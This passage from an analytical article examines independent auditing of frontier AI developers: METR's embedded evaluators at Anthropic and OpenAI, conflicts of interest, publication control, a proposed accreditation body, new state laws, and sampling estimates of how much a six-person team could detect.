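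Goodfire's position is more awkward. thezvi says its task looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a study written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers is closer to engineering help than to an audit.

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators. Reuters reported in October that they had also sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, though CNA adds that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. The fear has some basis, since the same details of a training method can matter both to competitors and to anyone judging the risk. In September, OpenAI listed four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets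 out what safety assessors should test*). One of the principles would give the company time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, if the period has a fixed end.

OpenAI's agreements include rules on disclosing conflicts, settling disputes and cooling-off periods before people move between auditor and company. *Frontier AI Auditing* would go further, with a public-interest body, modelled on the PCAOB, that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Such a body could also assign evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

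Laws may eventually replace some of these private agreements. Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues list it with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice among the rules leading developers to accept more formal procedures. They would like regulation to require comprehension audits by accredited outsiders once pilots have shown that the method works.

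#### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects that, with an employee's access, they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

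Something like this has already happened. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days on site. That is 18 working days between them, or about 144 hours at eight hours a day, roughly the time for three comprehension audits. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) takes this as a sign that the study was far from complete. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

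Other commentators are more positive about the agreement with METR. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security says outsiders bring different assumptions and ask questions that internal teams may not have considered. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls it exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for and hopes other developers copy it. Even thezvi, who thinks OpenAI has fallen short of its promise, is glad the company is working with credible partners when nobody forced it to.

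The two sides are partly talking about different tasks, since six evaluators can find out that a company has a problem but would miss most of the individual flaws. Suppose the six worked as many hours as the auditors in the proposed pilot, about 3,000 a quarter between them, and divided those hours as in the earlier two-tier budget, with 2,000 cases of which 40 have a serious flaw. They could do about 335 focused reviews and 37 deep audits. This would give them a 96% chance of confirming at least one flaw, but on average they would confirm only about three of the 40.

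This calculation makes the current arrangements look better than they are, because it assumes a random draw from a complete list. Krell says that when auditors look only where they had time to look, "the rest is sampling error dressed up as assurance". The problem is worse than sampling error, because auditors can't calculate the bias when they or the company choose the subjects.

More evaluators would help, and Krell suggests that Anthropic should add them as its models become more capable. But METR's six-person team could also learn something about the rest of the company without growing. If two members did only comprehension audits of randomly chosen contributions, they could complete about 22 a quarter. If 5% of contributions were failures and the auditors recognised each one they examined, they would have a 68% chance of finding at least one within a quarter and about a 99% chance within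 a year. The other four members could keep investigating whatever worried them most.
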